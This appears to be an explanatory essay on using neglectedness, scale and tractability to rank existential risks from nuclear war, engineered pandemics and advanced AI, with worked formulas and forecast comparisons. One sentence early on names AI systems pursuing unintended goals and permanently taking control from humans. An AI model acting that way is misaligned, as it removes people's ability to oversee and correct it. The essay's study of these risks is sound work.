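# How neglectedness affects the ranking of existential risks for a dedicated research group

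## What neglectedness means and how it enters a comparison of risks

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives. Philanthropic foundations and research groups weigh it alongside the size of a problem and how easy it is to make progress on. Many of these organizations are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They reason that the first people to work on a problem do the easiest useful tasks and leave harder ones for those who follow. If so, a researcher may do more good by working on a small risk that few people study than on a large one that thousands study.

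An institute of about ten researchers that wants to reduce existential risk and is free to choose its subject might compare nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Its directors could assign everyone to whichever risk seems largest, but ten more people might make more difference working on another.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war might put enough soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests for years, and the famine could leave too few survivors to rebuild. Someone could design a pathogen that spreads more easily and kills more often than any natural disease, then release it deliberately or by accident. AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work could pursue goals their developers never intended and permanently take control from humans.

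The definition leaves out many terrible events, such as a war that killed a billion people but from which civilization later recovered. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, used a wider category, global catastrophic risks, which runs from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilization or extinction. The choice of category affects the measured size of a risk. It also affects how much existing effort to count, because much work on weapons and disease has little to do with the worst outcomes.

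### Marginal and average value

Marginal value is the good that one more unit of effort, such as a researcher-year or a dollar, does given the effort others already make. It can differ greatly from the average value per unit.

In an invented example, four people work on risk A. The first cut the chance of extinction by 40 in a billion, the second by 24, the third by 12 and the fourth by 4, for a total of 80 and an average of 20. A fifth person, left with the tasks the others passed over, would add perhaps 3. Two people work on risk B and have achieved 12 and 8, for a total of 20 and an average of 10, and a third would add 6. Work on risk A has the higher total and average, but the next researcher would reduce the chance of extinction twice as much by working on risk B.

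Childhood vaccination is a real example of this. According to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter in the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have cost roughly $300 per life saved, at 2025 prices. Large funders such as Gavi have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes still open to an individual donor cost around $3,000 per life. An extra dollar therefore does less good than it did then, even though vaccination itself is no less useful.

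In a 2016 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, illustrated the distinction with two gold seams, one small and easy to dig, the other large and hard to dig. The first digger should go to the small seam and the next ten to the large one. Which seam has priority therefore depends on whether the question is about the next person (the marginal question) or about everybody (the total question). He thought the marginal question was the right one for individuals and small groups, and the total question was often the right one for a whole society.

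An institute of ten is small by that standard, though not always negligible. Ten people would add only 0.2% to a field of five thousand, but they would double a field of ten, where the last to join would find less to do than the first.

### The three-factor formula

Estimating marginal value directly is hard when the work is original research on an event that has never happened. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits it into three parts:

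$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

| Factor | Unit | What one has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Good done per 1% of the problem solved | How much better the world would be without the problem |
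| Tractability (or solvability) | % of the problem solved per 1% more effort | How much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve |
| Neglectedness | % increase in effort per extra person | How many people already work on it |

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in effort cancels between the second and third factors in the same way. This leaves the good done per extra person, which is the quantity the institute wanted. The same calculation works with an extra dollar instead of an extra person.

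Suppose 100 people work full time on a risk, solving it completely would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, and doubling the workforce would solve 1% of the problem. Solving 1% of the problem would then lower that probability by 0.01 percentage points. A 1% increase in effort solves about 0.01% of the problem, and one extra person is a 1% increase. Multiplying these three figures shows that one extra person would lower the probability of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. If 1,000 people already worked on the risk and nothing else changed, one more would be an increase of only 0.1% and would lower the probability by one in ten million.

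80,000 Hours converts each factor into a score on which two points mean a factor of ten, so users can add scores instead of multiplying the factors. The risk in the example gets 14 for scale, 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, a total of 26. A risk ten times larger with ten times the staff gets 16, 4 and 6, which is also 26 because the lower neglectedness score exactly offsets the higher scale score.

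The organization acknowledges that its scores are rough. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, a factor of 100, but considers a three-point gap, roughly a factor of 30, closer to a toss-up. An institute comparing three serious existential risks may well find that they all score within three points of one another.

### Tractability as an elasticity

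The same formula is shorter in calculus. Let V be the value achieved, S the share of the problem solved and W the total work on it. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dW} = \frac{dV}{dS} \times \frac{dS}{dW/W} \times \frac{1}{W}$$

The last factor, neglectedness, is one divided by total effort. It does not measure whether an area deserves more resources. Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it does.

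The middle factor sets a proportional change in work against the proportion of a solution that it yields. Economists call a ratio of proportional changes an elasticity. The best-known example is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change for each 1% change in price. (A strict elasticity would compare new progress with the progress people have already made, where the version above compares it with the whole solution. Switching between the two changes the units of scale to match, and the product stays the same.)

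Tractability is an elasticity. It measures how much progress results from a given percentage increase in effort, rather than how easy a problem is in the everyday sense. Because 1% of a large field is many more people than 1% of a small one, the two fields can have the same tractability even though each new person achieves far less in the large one. Tractability stays constant as a field grows only if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit. The formula holds for any pattern of returns, but the rule that an additional person achieves a tenth as much in a field ten times the size requires logarithmic returns.

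Under logarithmic returns, a doubling achieves about 70 times as much as a 1% increase, rather than the 100 times assumed in the example above. This correction is the same for every risk, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

### Where the method came from

The formula began as a checklist used by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that started as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and later operated as Open Philanthropy. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed choosing causes by their potential impact combined with underinvestment by other philanthropists, and knew of no established philanthropist who did so explicitly. Two years later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky set out three criteria. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a policy victory, tractability was the prospect of winning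 one, and crowdedness was how much existing advocates were already pushing for similar goals.

Karnofsky did not multiply the criteria together, because he thought his team could judge each one only roughly. He also warned that tractability depends partly on crowdedness, since gaps in existing efforts are a reason to expect progress. Berger used the same criteria to rank several global catastrophic risks and suggested why such risks attract little attention. Most of the benefit of preventing them goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread so thinly that no organized group has a reason to press for it. This explanation matters because 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons, not when they have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

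The mathematics came from Cotton-Barratt's work at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. He presented his version in the 2016 talk, and 80,000 Hours drew on his work when it rewrote its own method in 2017. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the main step was to replace a qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

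Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, points out that the informal checklist cannot rank two areas when each does better on at least one criterion. The institute will probably face such a choice, with one risk larger and another less crowded. The formula lets the institute compare them because, unlike the checklist, it sets a rate of exchange between size and crowdedness.

### Objections to the formula

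The formula fails when nobody works on a problem. With W at zero, the first researcher is an infinite percentage increase in effort, and tractability has no sensible value. Defenders of the formula answer that this is an edge case, and that price elasticities have the same defect at a price of zero but are still useful. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. W is well above zero for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but the institute may find nobody at work on some narrow topics within each risk. If it compares such topics, it should estimate directly what the first person would achieve.

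Critics also make a more serious objection, that the middle terms add nothing because they cancel. Multiplying the good done per Norwegian lighthouse by the number of lighthouses per extra person would give the same product. And anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal value, so it is unclear why it should be split into factors.

Cotton-Barratt conceded that the split is "mathematically trivial" but defended it because the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. A researcher with no idea what one more person would do for AI safety may still have a rough view of what doubling the field would do, and can count the people in it. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that comparing cost-effectiveness directly is sensible where good data on past projects exist, but that such data are usually missing for political advocacy and original research. On this account, the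 formula organizes estimates but adds no new information to them.

That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it implies that neglectedness matters less on its own than its place in the formula suggests.

Suppose the institute has counted 100 people working on a risk, then discovers a second group of 100. Neglectedness halves. If the institute judged tractability by imagining a doubling of the field, and keeps that judgement, its estimate of marginal value halves too. If it started instead from a specific project that still needs a researcher and that the second group is not pursuing, the project is worth as much as before. Adding that researcher now increases total effort by 0.5% rather than 1% but produces the same progress, so tractability doubles and cancels the fall in neglectedness. A headcount therefore matters only as evidence about what the next person can do.

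The same example shows how double counting can happen. An assessor who lowers a field's tractability score because the easy work is gone, and then divides by the number of people in the field, has penalized it twice for being crowded. Effective Altruism Concepts attributes this problem to vague boundaries between the criteria.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how the institute should use it. Some think a researcher's value falls in proportion to the effort others have already made, so a risk with a tenth of the staff can deserve equal attention even if it is a tenth of the size. Others think existential risks differ so much in size that crowding seldom changes their order. Sceptics think crowding is a poor guide to marginal value and that the institute should examine what its own people could achieve. Still others would look for neglected work within each risk instead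 of ranking whole risks by headcount, since even a crowded field can contain important questions that almost nobody studies.

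## The view that a researcher's value falls in proportion to the effort already made

Neglectedness deserves full weight only if returns are logarithmic. In essays and a technical report from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns to research tend to follow this pattern. He argued this for a single problem of unknown difficulty, extended the argument to fields of many problems, and used the result to compare existential risks.

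Few people dispute that the returns to research fall as more work is done. As Cotton-Barratt pointed out, the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) mattered much more than the 101st would. The rule specifies how fast returns fall, and if they fall more slowly than that, an institute has much less reason to prefer the smaller field.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

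Cotton-Barratt's argument is about one-off problems, mostly in research or political change, with no record of similar tasks to go by. For example, nobody can estimate how much work an economical fusion reactor needs, even to the nearest factor of ten, whereas a planner could estimate the budget for giving every child a laptop fairly well, hard as that would be to do. The argument does not cover work such as stockpiling masks before a pandemic, where buying twice as many protects roughly twice as many people.

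He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total effort needed to solve it. In his model, researchers don't know the difficulty in advance and gain nothing until they solve the problem. He counted uncertainty as deep if no tenfold range of difficulty seemed more than 30% likely to contain the true figure.

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with a 25% chance that the total falls in each of the four tenfold ranges in between. Working through the range from 10 to 100 takes 90 researcher-years, and working through the range from 100 to 1,000 takes 900. Each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so on average a researcher-year in the higher range adds a tenth as much.

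In general, let a be the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and b the most it could need. For any effort R between them, the chance of success and the extra chance from one more unit are

$$P(R) = \frac{\ln(R/a)}{\ln(b/a)}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dR} = \frac{1}{R\,\ln(b/a)}$$

For a given problem ln(b/a) is a constant, so the marginal chance of success is proportional to 1/R. This is neglectedness as the three-factor formula defines it. In the example:

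| Effort so far (researcher-years) | Chance that this much effort solves the problem | Chance that the next researcher-year solves it, judged at the outset | The same chance, once earlier work has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 690 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The last column is closer to an institute's position, since other people have usually worked on a problem already without solving it. Their failure rules out the lower difficulties and makes the remaining ones more likely, so the marginal chance becomes 1/(R ln(b/R)). In the example, the first tenfold increase in effort divides this chance by about seven, and the second divides it by about five. Crowding therefore reduces the marginal chance somewhat less than proportionally, especially as effort approaches the upper limit, though Cotton-Barratt regarded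 1/R as the key term in both versions.

An even spread is an approximation. A very uncertain person's beliefs would probably form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat line to keep the algebra simple. In the example he plotted, the flat line was never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

He also considered someone who doesn't know even the plausible range of difficulty. After R units of unsuccessful work, that person's beliefs should follow a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very high difficulties. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/R, where α sets how thin the tail is. This gives the full multiplier exactly, but most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit on difficulty than a value for α.

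The pattern can fail when more is known about the problem. Suppose a project combines a research problem of unknown difficulty with a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort, as in a vaccine programme, where someone has to manufacture the doses however easily the scientists find the formula. The total must be at least 1,000 and may well be just above it, so the early doublings of effort achieve nothing and a later one achieves a lot. Similarly, if a slow method is certain to work after 100,000 units, a large share of the probability of success lies near that figure.

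The model also implies that, for a given amount of work by others, a small group is less likely to be decisive when the problem's difficulty is more uncertain. Suppose that others will put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem, the institute's best guess is that it needs 1,050, and its ten staff will add 100 over a decade. If the institute relied on its best guess alone, it would expect its staff to turn failure into success. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, they raise the chance of success by ln(1,100/1,000)/ln(10,000), or about one percentage point. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses this model to argue that people who rely on a single estimate can greatly overstate the value of joining an effort.

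### From a chance of success to a value

Someone else might solve the problem later anyway, so the chance of success alone does not give the value of the research. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, therefore compared doing research now with doing it a year later. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and k is a constant, an extra unit of research now is worth kB/R. B corresponds to scale, k to tractability and 1/R to neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor formula, and he took the match as some evidence that the formula was robust.

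The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since one can split any marginal value into those three parts. The derivation adds a reason for tractability to stay roughly constant as a field grows, which comes directly from the assumption about difficulty.

It also suggests that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors. For a project that other people also fund, Cotton-Barratt arrived at

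$$\text{value of an extra dollar} \approx \frac{p}{\ln(y/R)} \times \frac{B}{\text{annual spending}}$$

where p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has risen from R to some higher level y. For fusion he guessed that annual spending was $5 billion, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there was a 50% chance of finding one by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar would then be worth about $22 to society. If spending had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same chance, the logarithm would double and the dollar would still be worth about $11. A hundredfold error about difficulty only halves the answer, whereas a hundredfold error about annual spending would change it by a factor of 100.

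The logarithm does not help with problems that may have no solution, or whose solution is clearly far off. Cotton-Barratt's examples were a perpetual motion machine and sending people to other stars. If an institute doubts that anyone could ever control AI systems much smarter than people, it would have to lower p, and halving p halves the value of the work.

The benefit of solving an existential risk usually depends on having the solution before the danger arrives, rather than on having it a year sooner. In a later comparison of risks, Cotton-Barratt accounts for this by asking how much work people will have done by the time the danger arrives.

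### A field of many problems

Work on a single problem of this kind achieves nothing until it succeeds, so its returns are smooth only in expectation. But reducing a large risk usually involves many separate problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued that actual progress in such a field should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumed that the problems are fairly different from one another and that their difficulties range somewhat smoothly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumed that harder problems are on the whole as valuable as easy ones, and that no discovery is worth vastly more than the next best.

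Suppose ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, and all are equally valuable. The easiest ten take 10 researcher-years in total, the middle ten take 100 and the hardest ten take 1,000. Cumulative effort rises from 10 to 110 to 1,110 researcher-years, and each roughly tenfold increase solves ten more problems.

Cotton-Barratt thought these assumptions fitted many real fields, though he accepted that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the largest benefits. In that case, returns fall faster than logarithmically and crowding matters even more. The assumption about exceptional discoveries is harder to defend for existential risk, because one reliable method of controlling advanced AI might be worth more than everything else in its field. He suggested returning to the one-problem model, or combining the two models, where one discovery dominates.

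The result might also depend on the order in which researchers tackle the problems. He considered three orders:

| Order | What the researchers know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The benefit and difficulty of every problem | Start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty |
| Easiest first | Difficulty only | Start with the least difficult problem |
| Parallel (he called it "naive") | Neither | Divide effort equally among all unsolved problems |

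Real researchers know something about their problems but not everything, so he expected their efficiency to lie between that of the optimal order and that of the parallel order. Working from the easiest problem upwards gives logarithmic returns, for the reason in the example. The optimal order also gives logarithmic returns over a central range if benefits vary less widely than difficulties, because the ratios of benefit to difficulty then also span several orders of magnitude.

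Parallel work fits the rule less well, as Cotton-Barratt showed with a spreadsheet simulation of 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest took 1 unit of effort and each of the others took 5% more than the one before, so the hardest took about 125. The researchers had solved 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000. Effort had grown fivefold, so under logarithmic returns marginal value would have fallen to a fifth, but it fell to about a quarter.

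The difference arises because the researchers divide their effort among fewer problems as they solve them. At 1,000 units of effort, they must do about eight times as much additional work on each unsolved problem to reach the next solution as they did at 200. But the number of unsolved problems has halved, from 84 to 42, so the next solution takes about four times as much work in total, rather than the five times that strict proportionality would give.

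The discrepancy grows towards the end of the list. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would give a factor of 2. When the list had 200 problems, and so covered more orders of magnitude, marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same range.

If the researchers solved the original 100 problems one at a time, starting with the easiest, they would stay closer to the rule. The next solution would take about 11 units of work after the first 200 units and 51 after 1,000, so marginal value would fall to 22% of its earlier level. This order is optimal because every problem has the same benefit. Marginal value therefore falls to 22% if the researchers know how hard each problem is and to about 25% if they have no idea, compared with the 20% that the rule implies.

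Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields show much of the discrepancy. He thought work in a field usually raises new questions, so researchers aren't left sharing fewer and fewer of them. The classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, was a possible exception.

In the simulation, returns are roughly logarithmic even when researchers choose badly. But he assumed evenly spaced difficulties and equal benefits, and research on nuclear, biological or AI risk may not meet those assumptions. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned to historical data on drug approvals and other kinds of progress for evidence from real fields.

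### A formula for comparing two risks

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the one-problem model to existential risk. His main interest was in whether AI safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives soon or later, but he also gave a version for any two risks, A and B:

$$\frac{v(A)}{v(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{c(A)}{c(B)} \times \frac{n(A)}{n(B)} \times \frac{r(B)}{r(A)}$$

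The left-hand side compares the marginal value of work on the two risks. The four ratios on the right have the following meanings:

- **Probability (p)** is the chance that humanity will have to face the risk. It is an absolute probability, so a danger expected late in the century counts for less if something else may destroy civilization first. The formula treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, which means that p alone represents the size of a risk.
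- **Spread of difficulty (c)** reflects how uncertain people are about the effort a solution needs. In the one-problem model it is 1/ln(b/a).
- **Relevance of present work (n)** is how useful a unit of work is now, compared with a unit done when the danger is close and people understand it better. If half of today's research on a distant threat will turn out to address the wrong version of it, n is about a half.
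- **Total effort (r)** is all the work that people will have done on the risk by the time it arrives. Cotton-Barratt weighted this effort by its relevance too, so a year of work done long before the danger counts for less than a year done when it is close. This ratio is inverted because more effort by others lowers the value of an extra researcher.

People know least about difficulty, but the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible effort needed seldom matters much. Suppose the effort needed for risk A could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, and the effort for risk B within three. The ratio for A is a thousand times larger, but the natural logarithms of the two ratios are 13.8 and 6.9, so an extra researcher on A has half the chance of success of one on B. Probabilities and workforces, by comparison, can easily differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Cotton-Barratt left the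 ratio out of his simpler version because it has so little effect. His reasoning holds only if both problems are soluble and the effort on each has reached the range where a solution is plausible.

The formula also assumes that the institute's work does not change how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt thought this unrealistic and built a second model in which work on a risk attracts more work later. This model replaces r with the total effort made so far and a ratio for how fast each field grows.

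### A 10% risk against a 1% risk

Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and 1,000 researchers work on it. Another has a 1% chance and 50 researchers. Suppose also that the difficulty of the two problems is equally uncertain, that present work is equally relevant to both, and that the ratio between the workforces will stay the same until the risks arrive.

| Factor | Smaller risk | Larger risk | Ratio in the formula (smaller to larger) |
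|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Spread of difficulty | Four orders of magnitude | Four orders of magnitude | 1 |
| Relevance of present work | Equal | Equal | 1 |
| Total effort | 50 researchers | 1,000 researchers | 20 |
| **Value of an extra researcher** | | | **2** |

An extra researcher does twice as much good on the smaller risk, which is a tenth as likely as the larger one but has a twentieth as many people working on it. An extra researcher would do equal good on either risk if the larger one had ten times as many people as the smaller, for example 500 people and 50. Above that ratio, the next researcher does more good on the smaller risk.

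The result holds for an institute of ten as well as for one person. Ten new researchers on the smaller risk would raise its workforce from 50 to 60 and lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.020 percentage points. On the larger risk, they would raise the workforce from 1,000 to 1,010 and lower the chance by about 0.011 points. The smaller risk's advantage falls from a factor of 2 for one researcher to about 1.8 for ten, because the later researchers join a field that already has slightly more people in it.

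An advantage of this size could easily disappear. If the difficulty of the smaller problem ranged over eight orders of magnitude rather than four, the two risks would rank equally. The same would happen if present work on the smaller risk were half as relevant, or if 50 people in other fields turned out to be doing equally useful work on it.

Uncertainty about the workforce, on the other hand, favours the smaller risk. Cotton-Barratt noted that the correct quantity is the expected value of 1/r, rather than one divided by the expected value of r. If the smaller risk is equally likely to have 25 or 75 researchers, the average is still 50, but the average of 1/25 and 1/75 is a third higher than 1/50, so its advantage rises from 2 to about 2.7.

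### The start and end of a field

Cotton-Barratt called logarithmic returns a law only in the sense that Moore's law (that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) is a law. Logarithmic returns are a good first approximation, but he expected the pattern to fail at the start and end of a field, with returns perhaps higher than logarithmic early on and lower late.

In the simulated field, marginal value at first falls more slowly than 1/R. If the researchers work from the easiest problem upwards, the next solution takes about 1 unit of effort when 1 unit has already been made, and about 2 units when 20 have been made. Marginal value has roughly halved, whereas a strict 1/R rule would cut it to a twentieth. The first few researchers hardly reduce the value of one another's work, because many problems are about as easy as the first.

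This affects the comparison of the two risks because a field of 50 people may be near its start. If both fields resembled the simulated one, with one researcher for each unit of effort, the next solution would take 3.5 units of effort in the smaller field and 51 in the larger. The ratio would be about 15 rather than 20, and the smaller risk's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

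The error is in the opposite direction when a field is nearly finished. Once researchers have solved nearly everything they can, another person adds almost nothing, though 1/R still gives a positive value. If the 1,000 people working on the larger risk were close to that point, the case for working on the smaller one would be stronger than the formula implies.

Cotton-Barratt found it useful to assume logarithmic returns partly because the assumption doesn't require knowing how far a field has progressed. An institute does need to know this when it compares a very new field with a mature one. He also warned that his comparison of risks depended heavily on the assumption, and that his conclusions could change substantially if returns fall at a different rate.

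## The view that the size of a risk outweighs crowding

The 1% risk ranked above the 10% risk in Cotton-Barratt's comparison because the workforces differed by a factor of 20 and the probabilities by a factor of only 10. People who put AI first usually accept that arithmetic but estimate the figures differently. They think AI is so much more likely than nuclear war or a pandemic to destroy humanity's prospects that the next researcher should work on it even if far more people worked on it than on the other two.

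### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is how many times more effort one risk can receive than another before the next researcher does more good on the other. Under the same assumptions as in that comparison, including logarithmic returns, the marginal value of work on each risk is proportional to p/r, its probability divided by the effort on it. Risks A and B are level when

$$\frac{p(A)}{r(A)} = \frac{p(B)}{r(B)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{r(A)}{r(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

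The break-even ratio is therefore just the ratio of the two probabilities.

The best-known probabilities come from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. His book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. On these figures, the next researcher would do more good on AI than on biological risk until AI had 3 times as many people, and more good on AI than on nuclear risk until it had 100 times as many. If 1,000 people worked on AI, those thresholds would be about 333 people on biological risk and 10 on nuclear risk.

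The break-even ratio of 3 between AI and biological risk is much less secure than the ratio of 100 between AI and nuclear risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the book, quotes Ord's caveat that the numbers should "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability." If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the first ratio could be anywhere from a third to 27, while the second would still be at least 11.

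If returns are logarithmic, every break-even ratio is finite, so once AI becomes crowded enough, the next researcher should work on another risk. The defensible version of the view is that the ratio of AI researchers to researchers on other risks is still well below break-even. Whether that is true depends on how many people work on each risk and who counts as working on it.

### Two mistakes in using neglectedness

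*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advises machine learning researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and warns of two common mistakes.

One mistake is to give neglectedness too much weight. It is often the easiest of the three factors to estimate, and researchers often dismiss a problem because others are already interested in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers should choose problems by the product of the three factors, rather than by whether neglectedness passes some threshold. An institute that refused to enter any field with more than 500 people would break this rule. If one risk was 50 times larger than another and had 10 times the staff, the next researcher would do five times as much good on the larger one, even if its staff numbered thousands.

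The warning fits existential risk well, because an institute can roughly count the people in a field in a few weeks, whereas estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An error in the probability changes the answer as much as an equal error in the headcount. Ignoring the probability because the headcount is easier to measure amounts to assuming that all three risks are the same size.

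The other mistake is to forget that the method applies to decisions at the margin. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it unsuitable for whole research communities, influential intellectuals or grantmakers, because if everyone left the crowded problems, those problems would become neglected. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI and 900 on biological risk, and that AI risk is three times as large, as Ord estimates. The next researcher then does slightly more good on biological risk. But if 500 AI researchers all switched for this reason, the fields would have 2,500 and 1,400 people, and the next researcher would do about 1.7 times as much good on AI. Only 75 should have switched, because after that the next researcher would do equal good in either field.

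Someone who could direct everyone's effort would divide it among the risks in proportion to their size. By Ord's figures, about 74% of the people would work on AI, 25% on biological risk and under 1% on nuclear risk. An institute of ten people can't bring about that division, but it can compare it with the actual one and join the field that has the smallest fraction of the people it would have under that division.

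### Why 80,000 Hours concentrated on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while continuing to advise people on many others. In April 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that AGI could plausibly arrive soon, that the risks are large, and that people have done fairly little work to reduce them. It adds that people can still influence AGI before laws and norms are set, and that the organization could help more people do so.

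Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. The change weakens the case for acting quickly more than the case for prioritizing AI risk, since the size of the risk over a century hardly depends on whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2034.

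One of 80,000 Hours' stated reasons for focusing on AI was the small amount of existing work on the risk, so a more crowded field would weaken the case for this strategy even if the risk stayed as large. 80,000 Hours describes the strategy as "taking a bet" and does not think that everyone who wants to maximize their impact should work on AI.

It also acknowledges that its decision will leave other areas more neglected. It will do little or no research on careers outside AI, except where another risk overlaps with AI, and it suggested that somebody might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. An adviser with a large audience is close to the kind of influential actor Hendrycks and Mazeika had in mind. If its readers follow its advice and move into AI, an additional researcher becomes more valuable in other fields. A ten-person institute that shares all of its beliefs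 about AI could then still do more good by working on biological risk.

### Other estimates of the three risks

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The largest set of comparable forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the organizers paid participants partly for predicting what the others would say.

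The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the results for AI alongside Ord's estimates, and Williams and the institute report the results for biological risk.

A newer survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, allows a partial comparison. In May and June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100, both from AI and from any cause. If AI progress to 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gave 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave 2%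 for AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. These shares set a minimum for the break-even ratio between AI and any other single risk.

| Estimate | AI | Biological | Nuclear | Break-even ratio, AI to biological | Break-even ratio, AI to nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 100 |
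| Experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% | 3 | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% | 32 | 5.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: death of over 10% by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress: share of all risk of death of over 10% | 67% | At most 33% | At most 33% | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress: share of the same | 30% | At most 70% | At most 70% | At least 0.4 | At least 0.4 |

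AI is the largest risk in every row about extinction or existential catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and AI might not rank first in the 2026 survey if AI progress is slow. The order of biological and nuclear risk is less stable. Ord considered engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the experts' median estimate for biological risk was nearly twice that for nuclear risk, but superforecasters thought nuclear war about six times as likely as disease to cause extinction.

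The experts' row combines forecasts from three panels, each covering the risk it knew best. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk. Williams reports that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, but the table gives 1.01% for biological risk and 0.55% for nuclear risk. The experts' ordering of these two risks therefore deserves little confidence.

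The two tournament groups differed by a factor of about eight on AI and seven on nuclear war, but both considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. An institute choosing between those two risks could therefore use either group's forecasts. On biological risk, however, the groups were more than 80 times apart. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converted the tournament's biological forecasts into annual risks of extinction and found the experts' figure 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. Using their forecasts instead of the experts' would raise AI's break-even ratio with biological risk from about 3 to about 32.

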